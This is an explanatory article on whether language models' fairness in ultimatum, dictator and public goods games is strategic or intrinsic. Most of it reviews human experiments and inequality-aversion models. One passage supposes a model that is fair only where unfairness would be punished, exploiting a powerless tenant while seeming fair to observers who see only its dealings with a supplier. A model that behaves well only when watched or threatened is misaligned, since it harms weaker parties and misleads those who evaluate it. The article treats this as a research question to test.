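# Economic-game tests of whether language models' fairness is strategic or intrinsic

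## What are the games, and what makes fairness strategic or intrinsic?

Economic games are short exercises with fixed rules in which players divide money or decide how much to contribute to a common purpose. Economists and psychologists have used them for decades to study fairness and cooperation in people. More recently, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe the rules in text and record the model's choice.

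Models often choose generously, but a model that splits a sum evenly with a stranger may do so for at least two reasons. It may split evenly by default, or it may do so because the rules let the stranger refuse a bad offer and leave both with nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* that generous behavior alone doesn't show whether a model has learned a general pattern for dealing with others or is responding to cues in one particular game. To separate the explanations, researchers compare games that differ mainly in what the other player can do in return.

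Each game comes with a prediction for purely selfish players. Economists usually assume that such players want only to maximize their own earnings and correctly work out what will happen at later stages of the game (Fehr and Gächter, 1999, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*).

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) traces the first experiment to September 1977, when Güth obtained 1,000 German marks to run it.

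The proposer divides a sum *p*, keeping *x* and offering *y* to the responder, so that *x* + *y* = *p*. The players earn δ*x* and δ*y*, where δ is 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if not. A selfish responder accepts any positive *y*, because rejecting it earns zero. A selfish proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount the rules allow, which is 1 token when the sum is 100.

The prediction of a tiny offer depends on the responder's threats being empty. Suppose the responder vows to refuse anything under 50 tokens. If the proposer believes the vow, their best offer is 50. Neither player could then gain by changing strategy alone, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. Vows with other thresholds can support any other division in the same way. But a selfish responder offered 1 token would earn more by accepting it than by keeping the vow. Game theorists therefore discard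 equilibria that rest on such threats, which leaves only the tiny offer.

In practice, people typically offer 40 to 50 percent and often refuse low offers. Güth and Kocher note that, given these refusal rates, a proposer earns the most by offering about 40 percent or an even split. So a proposer who cares nothing about fairness but accurately predicts how people respond would make an offer that looks fair.

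In some experiments, the responder states a minimum acceptable offer before seeing the proposal. The deal goes through only if the offer reaches that minimum. A purely selfish responder would state the smallest positive amount.

The dictator game removes the recipient's option to refuse. One player, the dictator, decides how to split the sum. A selfish dictator would give nothing, whatever they believe about the recipient, because the recipient has no move to make. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which had models play both games with 100 tokens at stake, puts the typical human gift at 20 to 30 percent.

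### The public goods game and peer punishment

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player keeps tokens or puts them in a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, write the earnings of player *i* as

*e* − *cᵢ* + α(*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*)

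where *e* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *cᵢ* is player *i*'s contribution, *n* is the number of players and α is what each player gets back per token in the pot. The game requires α to lie between 1/*n* and 1. Below 1, a token returns less to its giver than it cost. Above 1/*n*, it returns more to the group as a whole than it cost.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) gave four players 20 tokens each and paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. A player who contributes one token therefore has a net loss of 0.6. The other three players gain 0.4 each, so the group turns 1 token into 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes.

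A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the rest of the group does. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. If only one player contributes, that player ends with 8 and the others with 28. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing and finish with 20 each, although they would each have had 32 if everyone had contributed everything.

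Peer punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and may pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Herrmann and colleagues' version, a player could assign up to ten deduction points to each other member of the group. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. Five points would cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 29, below the 32 that full contribution would have brought, and would cost the punishers 5 tokens in total.

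Selfish players would never pay to fine others, because the contributions are already in by the time punishment is possible, and spending a token on a fine only makes the punisher poorer. Fehr and Gächter reason that since everyone can work this out, no one fears a fine, and selfish players contribute nothing with or without the punishment stage. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds does not change this. No selfish player punishes or contributes in the last round, so nothing done in the round before can influence it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. However, the people in Fehr and Gächter's experiments did punish free riders, and they contributed far more when punishment was possible.

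As in the ultimatum game, expecting retaliation can make a selfish player behave well. Someone who cares only about money has a good reason to contribute if they expect the rest of the group to fine them for not doing so.

### Two patterns of fairness

Psychologists studied this distinction long before language models. Van Dijk, de Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness*, asked whether bargainers truly want to be fair or use fairness to improve their own outcomes. The two motives are hard to tell apart because either can lead to a fair offer.

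Strategic fairness means sharing or cooperating because unfairness would lead to a penalty, such as a refused offer or a fine. Intrinsic fairness means sharing or cooperating that persists when the other side cannot retaliate. For a language model, both terms describe patterns of behavior across games and do not imply that the model feels sympathy, guilt or anything else. A model that gives half to a powerless recipient counts as intrinsically fair even if it does so only because "split" and "equally" often appear together in its training text.

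The patterns look like this in their pure forms:

| Player | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Contribution with punishment | Contribution without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, and expects others to be selfish | Smallest possible | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Selfish, but expects refusals and fines | Enough to avoid refusal | Nothing | Enough to avoid fines | Nothing |
| Fair whatever the others can do | About half | About half | High | Equally high |

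Two numbers summarize the comparisons. The offer gap is the mean ultimatum offer minus the mean dictator gift, each as a share of the sum being divided. A player who offers 45 of 100 tokens in the ultimatum game and gives 25 in the dictator game has an offer gap of 20 percentage points. The simplest reading is that this player would give 25 tokens anyway and offers the other 20 only because the recipient can reject the offer. The punishment effect is the mean contribution when peer punishment is possible minus the mean when it is not.

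Neither number is very informative without the underlying levels. For example, the offer gap is zero for a player who offers half in both games and also for one who offers nothing in either.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the ultimatum and dictator games to test whether fairness alone could explain why people make substantial offers. They concluded that it could not, because the two games produced significantly different outcomes when real money was at stake. This result is consistent with the same person having both strategic and intrinsic motives. Capraro and colleagues cite evidence that proposers typically offer more than the minimum they think the responder will accept, which led the economist Colin Camerer to judge part of their generosity "altruistic rather than strategic".

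Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018) note in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* that researchers usually attribute the gap between the two games to strategic thinking, but that the games may also arouse people's concern for others to different degrees. Giving in the dictator game also need not be altruistic. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how closely models' judgments and choices match people's, lists fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as other possible reasons. Intrinsic fairness, as defined here, includes all of these.

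### How a language model comes to play

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this in pretraining, by predicting how passages from an enormous body of mostly human writing continue. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a description of a game with a choice, but it may equally continue with more description.

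Instruction tuning trains this text predictor to follow requests, using examples of good responses. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) describes the steps: people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. A reasoning model is further trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In an ultimatum game, that chain might include an estimate of the lowest offer the responder would accept.

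The experimenter then writes a prompt that states the rules. In the dictator game of *Sparks of Rationality*, the model receives between 5 and 15 dollars and must say how many whole dollars it will give the other player, keeping the rest. The study repeats the question in several wordings. To turn this into an ultimatum game, the experimenter must add that the other player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing.

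A game can test strategic fairness in proposers only if a refusal costs the proposer money, because otherwise a selfish proposer has no reason to fear one. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, set the games in everyday stories and struggled to explain convincingly why a refusal should also cost the proposer money. They settled on a version in which only the responder loses. This suited their purpose of seeing whether models acting as responders would refuse unfair offers, but it would not test whether proposers are fair for strategic reasons.

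A model's answer can also vary from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and at zero the model always gives its most probable response. At higher settings, experimenters run the same prompt many times and average the offers. Horton calls a model used as a simulated subject *homo silicus*.

Unlike paid players in a laboratory, the model does not get the money. Forsythe and colleagues found that they could replicate the outcome of the ultimatum game only when they paid their players. A described payoff might affect a model much as a real one affects a person, since the model learned from text in which payoffs mattered to people, but that is an assumption.

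### What a model might have learned from human text

Horton and colleagues distinguish two ways a model acquires knowledge of social life. One is through the research literature, which includes theories of fairness and reports of experiments. The other is through everything else people write, where they bargain, complain, keep promises and cheat. In their examples from the Bible, the prophet Amos condemns merchants who use dishonest scales, and a proverb describes a buyer who criticizes the goods and then boasts about the purchase.

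Writing of this kind describes fair acts and the norms behind them. It also describes the strategic reasons for treating people well if they can take their business elsewhere, tell others or retaliate. A model trained to predict such text could learn to share out of habit, to share when being unfair would hurt its own interests, or to mix the two depending on the situation. Instruction tuning might then change the balance, for instance if human raters reward even-handed answers regardless of who has more power.

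The difference between strategic and intrinsic fairness matters most outside games. Chan and colleagues expect models to assist people in high-stakes negotiations and conflicts, and think that many consequential dealings may come to involve no humans. Some parties to these dealings can protect themselves better than others. A supplier with other customers can walk away from a bad contract, while a tenant with nowhere else to go may have to sign. A model that had learned to be fair only when it benefits would treat the supplier fairly and exploit the tenant, and anyone who had watched it deal only with suppliers would have judged it fair. The danger would also grow with the power of the model or whoever it acts for, because fewer people could then penalize unfairness.

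The games can test the hypothesis that a model's fairness is strategic. If it is, the model should offer much more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where it should give almost nothing. Its contributions to a public good should also fall sharply when the punishment stage is removed. Gifts and contributions that hold up when the other players can't respond would count against the hypothesis.

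## What can a difference between two games prove?

An offer depends on what the proposer wants and how likely they think a refusal is, but the experimenter sees only the offer. Comparing offers in the ultimatum and dictator games helps infer motives, although several kinds of player can produce the same difference in offers.

### The best offer for a selfish proposer

Take a selfish proposer who has 100 tokens to divide and doesn't know the responder's minimum acceptable offer. An offer of *s* leaves the proposer with 100 − *s* if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so the proposer's expected earnings are

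(100 − *s*) × P(accept *s*)

where P(accept *s*) is the chance of acceptance as the proposer sees it.

Suppose the proposer thinks that responders' minimums run evenly from 0 to 50 tokens. An offer of 30 then has a 60 percent chance of success and earns 70 × 0.6 = 42 tokens on average. An offer of 40 earns 60 × 0.8 = 48, and an offer of 50 earns 50 for certain. Offering more than 50 only gives tokens away, so the best offer is 50. If the proposer thinks the minimums run from 0 to 30, the best offer is 30, which is certain to be accepted and leaves 70 tokens. A proposer who expects responders to accept anything above zero offers 1 token.

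These three proposers are equally selfish, and all of them would give nothing as dictators. The one with the 50-point offer gap looks perfectly fair in the ultimatum game. The others have gaps of 30 and 1 percentage points, and the gaps differ only because the proposers expect different amounts of resistance.

### Adding a dislike of inequality

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a simple formula for players who care about fairness. A player who earns *x* while the other earns *y* has a utility of

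*x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α is how much the player minds being behind and β is how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. Both are zero for a selfish player.

A dictator who gives away *s* tokens, up to half the sum, keeps 100 − *s* and ends up 100 − 2*s* ahead. Their utility is

100 − *s* − β(100 − 2*s*)

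Up to the even split, each token given lowers the dictator's own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs by 2, which is worth 2β to the dictator. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5.

In the ultimatum game, α determines which offers responders refuse. Accepting an offer of *s* tokens, when *s* is less than half of the 100, gives a responder a utility of *s* − α(100 − 2*s*), and refusing gives zero. The minimum acceptable offer is therefore 100α/(1 + 2α), which is 25 tokens when α is 0.5, about 33 when it is 1 and about 44 when it is 4.

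To match results from experiments on people, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of responders accept any offer, 30 percent require at least 25 tokens, 30 percent at least 33, and 10 percent at least 44. A selfish proposer who knows this offers 33, which gives a 90 percent chance of keeping 67. That earns 60 on average, more than the 56 they would keep for certain by offering 44. A proposer with a β of 0.25, who mildly dislikes being ahead, prefers to offer 44 because it removes the risk of refusal and also reduces the inequality.

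| Type of proposer | Assumed share of people | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Offer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 30% | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Mildly averse to being ahead (β = 0.25) | 30% | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Strongly averse to being ahead (β = 0.6) | 40% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The middle type, who cares a little about fairness, has the largest gap, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a more selfish player. Averages can also mislead. On average, this population would offer 43 tokens and give 20, a gap of 23, but nobody in it has a gap close to that. The same problem arises when researchers average over several language models, or over repeated runs of one model that sometimes splits evenly and sometimes keeps everything.

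The formula wrongly predicts that dictators give either half or nothing. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt fix this by letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the inequality. If it grows with the square of the inequality, for example, so that the dictator's utility is 100 − *s* − *b*(100 − 2*s*)², the best gift is 50 − 1/(8*b*), or 25 tokens when *b* is 0.005.

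If this dictator becomes the proposer and believes responders' minimums range from 0 to 30, they offer 30, and their gap is 5 points. A selfish player with the same beliefs has a gap of 30. Someone who would give 35 anyway has no gap, because 35 already exceeds any minimum a responder might set. The gap measures only how much the threat of refusal adds to the gift, so a generous player can have a small gap even if they would respond strongly to the threat were they less generous.

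### Zero gaps, noisy choices and negative gaps

A gap of zero can come from an intrinsically fair player, from a selfish one who expects responders to accept anything, or from one who overlooks the refusal rule and repeats whatever they would give as a dictator. The opposite mistake matters more here. A selfish player who wrongly assumes that the recipient can always refuse might offer half in both games, and this entirely strategic fairness would produce the same results as intrinsic fairness. A language model that knows the ultimatum game well and mistakes the dictator game for another example of it could behave this way.

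The size of the offers rules out some of these explanations. A player who gives almost nothing in both games clearly isn't intrinsically fair. If a player gives half in both, the experimenter still has to check that the player understood the rules, for instance by asking what happens when the recipient objects.

Random choice can also look like generosity. A player who picks any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability gives 50 on average in both games. Partly random choice has a similar effect. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of each choice is proportional to e^(λ × earnings), where a higher λ makes low-earning choices rarer. With λ at 0.035, a selfish dictator gives 25 tokens on average.

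Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, used data from Dutch students to estimate how noisy players were in each of two games and predict their offers in the other. The predictions agreed well with the data in both directions. But noise alone should make larger gifts steadily rarer, and Capraro and colleagues report that people's gifts cluster at nothing and at half. Simple noise doesn't explain the cluster at half, and readers can't see that cluster if an experimenter publishes only the mean.

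A negative gap, where the player gives more as a dictator than they offer in the ultimatum game, is harder to explain. As dictator, the player chooses the split they like best. Offering less in the ultimatum game would mean proposing a split they like less, with no better chance of acceptance. So a player never has a negative gap if they have the same preferences in both games and think that higher offers are at least as likely to be accepted.

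People sometimes refuse offers for being too generous. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, found that 43 percent of Dutch responders would turn down very high offers as well as very low ones. But such refusals could produce a negative gap only in someone who would give away more than half. Otherwise, a negative gap points to error or to a change in attitude between the games. For instance, a player might treat the dictator game as a request for charity and the ultimatum game as a contest.

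| Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Offer gap | Possible explanations | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half | About half | Near zero | Intrinsically fair; selfish but assumes the recipient can refuse in both games; random choices that average half | Ask about the rules; look at the spread of choices |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Selfish and expects acceptance; selfish and overlooks the refusal rule | Ask about the rules and the chance of refusal |
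| A third to half | Near zero | Large | Expects refusals, and is selfish or only mildly averse to inequality | State exactly which offers the responder will refuse |
| 40 to 50 percent | 20 to 30 percent | Moderate | Both motives in one player; a mixture of fair and strategic players; noise | Look at individual players and the spread of choices |
| Below the gift | Above the offer | Negative | Error; wording that prompts different attitudes | Repeat the games and reword them |

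### Separating beliefs from preferences

The ultimatum game alone can't separate these motives. Castillo, Cross and Freer cite the economist Charles Manski's general result that observers can't work out a person's decision rule from their choices without knowing their beliefs. An offer of 50 may come from a selfish proposer who fears refusal or from a proposer whose β is above 0.5. The dictator game helps because beliefs about refusal don't affect the best gift. But if a player gives little in both games, the experimenter still can't tell whether the player would respond to a threat they took seriously.

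One solution is to ask proposers which offers they expect people to accept. Bellemare and colleagues gave 377 Dutch proposers 10 euros' worth of points to divide in an ultimatum game. After the proposers had chosen, so that the question could not influence their offers, they were asked how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. Their answers differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates.

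The conclusions about proposers' motives depended heavily on what proposers were assumed to believe about acceptance rates. Bellemare and colleagues estimated proposers' preferences from the ultimatum game and used them to predict what a separate group of dictators would give. When they assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates, they predicted that 67 percent of dictators would give nothing and that almost none would give 45 percent of the sum, which was in fact the most common gift. When they used the proposers' stated beliefs instead, they predicted the overall pattern of gifts quite well. Assuming accurate beliefs had led them to mistake much of the proposers' fairness for strategy.

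Their estimates also suggest that people can make similar offers for different reasons. Young, highly educated men made fair offers mainly because they thought responders were less likely to refuse them, while older, less educated men made them because they disliked inequality.

Stated beliefs also have problems. Proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked how many people would accept than when asked how many would reject. Those who were optimistic about acceptance also tended to mind less about earning less than the other player, so beliefs and preferences weren't independent. An offer above the one that maximizes expected earnings may also reflect caution. With Fehr and Schmidt's mix of responders, a selfish player who dislikes risk might well offer 44 tokens and keep 56 for certain, rather than risk rejection with a lower offer that would earn 60 on average.

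An experimenter can avoid most of these difficulties by telling the proposer the refusal rule. Suppose the proposer learns that the responder is a computer program that accepts any offer of at least 30 out of 100 tokens. A selfish proposer should offer exactly 30, while one who strongly dislikes being ahead should still offer half if they care about the program's share as they would a person's. If the program's minimum is 60, an even split earns nothing, so a selfish proposer should offer 60. Someone who keeps offering 50 either strongly dislikes being behind or isn't using the rule. With a language model, the experimenter can change the minimum by editing one number in the prompt.

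### Does removing the refusal change the game?

Even if an experiment controls for beliefs, the comparison assumes that preferences stay the same when the recipient can no longer refuse. That may be wrong, because adding or removing an option can change what a situation seems to be about. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist John List in which dictators had 10 dollars, recipients had 5, and about 70 percent of dictators gave something. When List also allowed dictators to take a dollar from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20 percent took the dollar. In another experiment, some people paid a dollar to avoid playing the dictator game.

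Responders are sensitive to context too. In another study that Capraro and colleagues cite, people turned down more offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which responders demanded more when a person had chosen the offer than when a random device had generated it. Fehr and Schmidt accept that α probably differed between the two conditions, but argue that it should remain stable across games in which people choose the offers.

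Better designs change less between the games. In the version by Chan and colleagues, the recipient can still refuse, but a refusal forfeits only the recipient's own share. The game still looks like a negotiation, but a selfish proposer has nothing to lose from a refusal. Experimenters working with people have also weakened the power to refuse by degrees. Another approach lets the proposer choose the rules. Shor (2009), in *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, considers a game in which the proposer first chooses between a dictator game and an ultimatum game. Selfish proposers who expect refusals should choose the dictator game and keep everything. The proposer sees both sets of rules at once, so a difference in how the two games are described can't explain the result.

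Wording effects make the difference between offers in the two games harder to interpret than giving in the dictator game alone. If a player understands that the recipient can't refuse and still gives half, fear of refusal isn't the reason, though the wording may have influenced the gift in other ways. If the player offers more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, the increase might be a response to the threat of refusal or to a description that sounds like bargaining.

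### What the punishment effect combines

A selfish player in the public goods game should contribute if the expected fine for free riding exceeds the gain. In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, and four deduction points cancel that gain. For players who withhold less, one point cancels the gain from every five tokens withheld.

Free riders in that experiment often had good reason to fear fines. Participants in Boston spent an average of 2.74 points fining each group member who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. A free rider facing three full contributors could therefore expect to be fined about 8 points and lose 25 tokens, twice the gain from free riding. However, fines deter free riding only if contributors can avoid them. In some of the 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied, participants fined high contributors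 as heavily as low ones, which would leave a selfish player with little reason to contribute.

Fear of fines explains only part of the effect of punishment, because many people contribute only if they expect others to. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, even players who strongly dislike being ahead will withhold their tokens if they expect to be exploited. With four players and a return of 0.4 per token, one committed free rider makes zero contributions the only equilibrium. A low contribution without punishment may therefore come from a fair player who doesn't trust the group. Fines can change that player's behavior by making the others more likely to contribute.

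This can produce a large punishment effect without any change in preferences. Using the same assumed mix of people, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that in a typical game with a return of 0.5 per token, only 2.6 percent of randomly formed groups of four would consist entirely of players willing to cooperate without punishment. They estimated that with punishment, 61 percent of groups could sustain full contributions.

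In *Punishing Free-riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) separated the effect of fearing a fine from the effect of expecting others to contribute. They gave Japanese students 800 yen each, in groups of three, and let them contribute once to the other members. Some students faced no fines. Others learned that they alone could be fined and that the rest of the group didn't know this, so only fear of the fine could raise their contributions. In a third condition, everyone could be fined and knew it. Average contributions in the three conditions were 240, 346 and 435 yen. Fear of the fine added 106 yen, and confidence that others would also contribute added another 89.

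A second experiment, in which the players themselves paid for the fines, gave similar increases of 86 and 91 yen, although neither was statistically significant on its own. Shinada and Yamagishi caution that the balance between the two influences depends on the size of the fines and the other stakes.

Money alone doesn't explain even the response to being the only target. In the first experiment, a fine took half of whatever the player had kept, so someone who kept all 800 yen would still have 400 after a fine, but would have none of it left after contributing everything. A player interested only in money would have ignored the threat. Some students may have responded to the disapproval a fine implies, or to the hint that contributing was expected.

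When groups play repeatedly, learning adds to the effect. In 15 of the 16 cities, people who contributed less than average and were then fined tended to contribute more in the next round, though the increase was statistically significant in only 11. Without punishment, contributions usually decline over the rounds. An average over ten rounds combines these reactions with the anticipation of fines. In the first round, nobody has yet paid a fine or seen what the others do. Fehr and Schmidt note that contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment were already significantly higher with punishment in that round. An experimenter can isolate anticipation in a language model by running a single round in a new conversation. Following Shinada and Yamagishi, the experimenter can then vary whether the fines apply to the model alone or to the whole group.

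## How much does human fairness depend on the other side's power to retaliate?

People offer more to someone who can refuse, but most still give something to someone who can't. Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis of ultimatum experiments drew on 75 results from 37 papers, according to Güth and Kocher, and put the mean offer at about 40 percent of the sum. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games put the mean gift at about 28 percent. The difference of 12 percentage points is a rough estimate of the human offer gap.

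This figure is rough because the two analyses pooled different experiments, with different players and instructions. Closer comparisons give similar or larger figures. In classroom games run by the company MobLab, students' first offers were about 11 points higher in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, regardless of how many rounds they were going to play. In a Hungarian experiment described below, the same proposers made offers under both sets of rules, and the gap was 24 points. Forsythe and colleagues found that doubling the money didn't remove the difference between the games.

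Güth and Kocher report that acceptance rates in the ultimatum game approach zero quite quickly once offers drop below 20 percent. People don't learn to accept less with experience. In one experiment they cite, participants played 100 rounds with changing partners and soon converged on an even split.

Even splits become rare when proposers have paid for their role. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and the right to be proposer sold for about twice as much as the right to be responder. Offers then settled near a third of the sum, which was still far more than the smallest possible offer. People seem to have adjusted their idea of a fair share to what each side had paid.

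Güth and Kocher also object to the usual way of measuring the gap, because recipients in most dictator experiments lose both the power to refuse and any means of showing displeasure. They recommend comparing the ultimatum game with the impunity game. As in Chan and colleagues' version, a refusal costs only the recipient, but in the impunity game the dictator hears about it. A dictator who gives more in the impunity game than in the ordinary dictator game would be reacting to disapproval, since the dictator's own money is not at risk.

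In another variant, the Yes-No game, the responder can still refuse the offer but can't see how much it is, so a low offer can't provoke a refusal. In the first laboratory study of this game, proposers offered less than in the ultimatum game but more than in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say.

### Weakening the responder by degrees

*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) varies the recipient's power between the levels in the ultimatum and dictator games by letting both players keep a fraction *k* of their proposed shares after a refusal. When *k* is 0, they get nothing, as in the ultimatum game. When *k* is 1, refusing has no effect, so the recipient is as powerless as in the dictator game. When *k* is 0.9, a refusal costs each player a tenth of their share.

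Purely selfish players would behave as in the ultimatum game at every value of *k* below 1, because refusing would always cost the responder something. But Suleiman's participants offered about 50 percent more when a refusal destroyed at least 80 percent of the split than when it destroyed 20 percent or less.

*Why do people veto?* (Güth and Kovács, 2000) reports a similar experiment with 80 participants in Debrecen, Hungary. Proposers divided 3,000 forints, worth about 12 dollars, and made a separate offer for each of four values of *k*. Responders had another 1,500 forints, which they could use to bid for the power to refuse the offer. A random price then determined whether they got that power.

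| Fraction that survives a refusal (*k*) | Mean offer, first round | Mean minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ultimatum game) | 36% | 42% |
| 1/3 | 28% | 44% |
| 2/3 | 25% | 44% |
| 1 (dictator game) | 12% | – |

The lowest offers responders would accept hardly varied with *k*, though this measure covers only responders who bid something for the power to refuse. Proposers' offers fell by two thirds across the range of *k*. Proposers were therefore responding to how much a refusal would hurt them, or to a mistaken expectation that responders' demands would change with *k*.

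Fear of losing money can't explain all of the offers in the middle of the scale. When *k* was 2/3, a proposer who kept everything would still have had 2,000 forints after a refusal, compared with 1,500 from an even split. Any offer above a third of the sum would have left the proposer with less than 2,000, even if it was certain to be accepted. Yet offers at this level of *k* clustered at the even split as well as near zero. Many proposers chose something in between, which looks like a compromise between fairness and strategy.

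Fellner and Güth (2003), in *What limits escalation?*, varied how much each player lost when a responder refused an offer. Proposers became greedier the more of their share they would keep after a refusal. Responders paid some attention to their own losses but largely punished greed regardless of what it cost them.

### Powerless recipients sometimes do better

Proposers sometimes offer more to a recipient with no power than to one with a little. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) used another modified ultimatum game and found that proposers lowered their offers as the balance of power moved in their favor, then raised them when the recipient had no power at all. Complete powerlessness changed how proposers saw the situation and made them feel responsible for the other person. Suleiman had found the same reversal, with powerless recipients receiving more than those who could destroy a fifth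 of the split.

Güth and Kovács found no reversal, but their design may have weakened the feeling of responsibility. Recipients were powerless only because they hadn't bid enough for the power to refuse, and they kept their unspent money. With that money included, a gift of 12 percent left the recipient with about 40 percent of the pair's total. Suleiman's dictators gave 28 percent to recipients who had no such money.

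Recipients are bad at predicting how others will treat them when they have no power. In *Less power or powerless?*, recipients failed to foresee the kindness and preferred to have a little power. The Hungarian responders made the opposite mistake, expecting to receive 34 percent of the sum when powerless, nearly three times what proposers gave.

A test that compares only offers to people with no power to retaliate and offers to people with full power would miss a dip in between. The gap between those offers could look small because people are generous to the powerless, even though they would exploit someone with a weak means of defense.

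### Threats that depend on a group

Workers, tenants and citizens often have to act together to resist someone more powerful. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, built this need for joint action into an ultimatum game for 256 Finnish students. In each group, one proposer divided 100 points with three responders and could keep up to 70. Each responder could then spend up to 10 points on a joint attempt to wipe out the proposer's earnings for that round. Responders kept whatever they hadn't spent, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

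The experiment's four versions differed in how many points the responders needed to spend for a good chance of success. An even split would have given the three responders 75 points in total.

| How easily responders could refuse | Mean total offer | Successful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | – |
| Hard | 52 | 2% |
| Medium | 63 | 16% |
| Easy | 66 | 38% |

Responders who could refuse an offer, but whose refusals rarely succeeded, did no better than those who couldn't refuse at all. The students' ideas of fairness didn't follow the same pattern. When they were asked afterwards what a fair proposer would keep, their answers didn't differ significantly between versions of the game, although the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

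Proposers changed their offers as soon as they learned that responders could refuse, before losing any points, and later refusals had no detectable effect on their offers. But the immediate reaction was smaller than the averages suggest. In the round before anyone knew about refusals, proposers already offered 56 points in the easy version and 46 in the impossible version. One round later, they offered 67 and 49. The earlier difference wasn't statistically significant, but it accounts for about half of the later one.

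### Who lowers their offers?

Average offers hide large differences between people. Van Dijk and colleagues first had students in Leiden make nine choices between ways of dividing points with a stranger who had no say. They classified students as "prosocial" if they consistently chose equal divisions with a high joint total, and as "proself" if they consistently maximized their own points or their lead over the other person. All the students then proposed how to divide 100 chips with another player. For half of them, a refusal would leave both players with nothing, while for the rest, each player would lose only a tenth of their share.

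| Proposers | Mean offer when a refusal destroys everything | Mean offer when it destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Proself (71 students) | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| Prosocial (89 students) | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Both groups | 47.3 | 38.7 |

The two groups made almost the same offers when the responder could do real damage. When the responder could do little, only the proself students offered significantly less. They also rated their offers as less likely to please the responder or to be accepted, so they hadn't simply misjudged what responders would think.

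Even the proself students were far from purely selfish, offering 32 chips on average. An offer above 10 could never have left them better off than keeping everything, because anyone who kept all 100 chips would still have had at least 90 after a refusal. The experimenters gave recipients this weak threat rather than no power at all so that they would still have a response to make. The results therefore don't show what either group would have given as dictators.

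In a separate experiment in Maastricht, van Dijk and colleagues varied whether responders knew that each chip was worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. Equal earnings required an offer of about 67 chips. When responders knew this, proself students offered 58 chips and prosocial students offered 59. When responders didn't know, a nearly even split of the chips could pass for a fair offer. Prosocial students then offered 56 chips, but proself students offered 43, which would have given the responder only about 28 percent of the money.

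About 40% of the classified students in each experiment were proself. The overall drop in offers therefore came mainly from a large minority who were fair as long as the other side would notice and punish unfairness.

### Is giving to a powerless person intrinsic?

Economists and psychologists disagree about whether dictator gifts show a wish for the recipient to have more money.

Several experiments suggest that many dictators would rather not have to decide how much to give. In John List's experiment, giving nothing became the most common choice when dictators could also take a dollar from the recipient. Capraro and colleagues report that two later studies found similar results. If dictators cared only about the final amounts, adding an option that most of them rejected shouldn't have changed their choice among the others. Capraro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some people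 gave money when they had to play the dictator game, but took the full sum and left the recipient with nothing when they were offered it for not playing.

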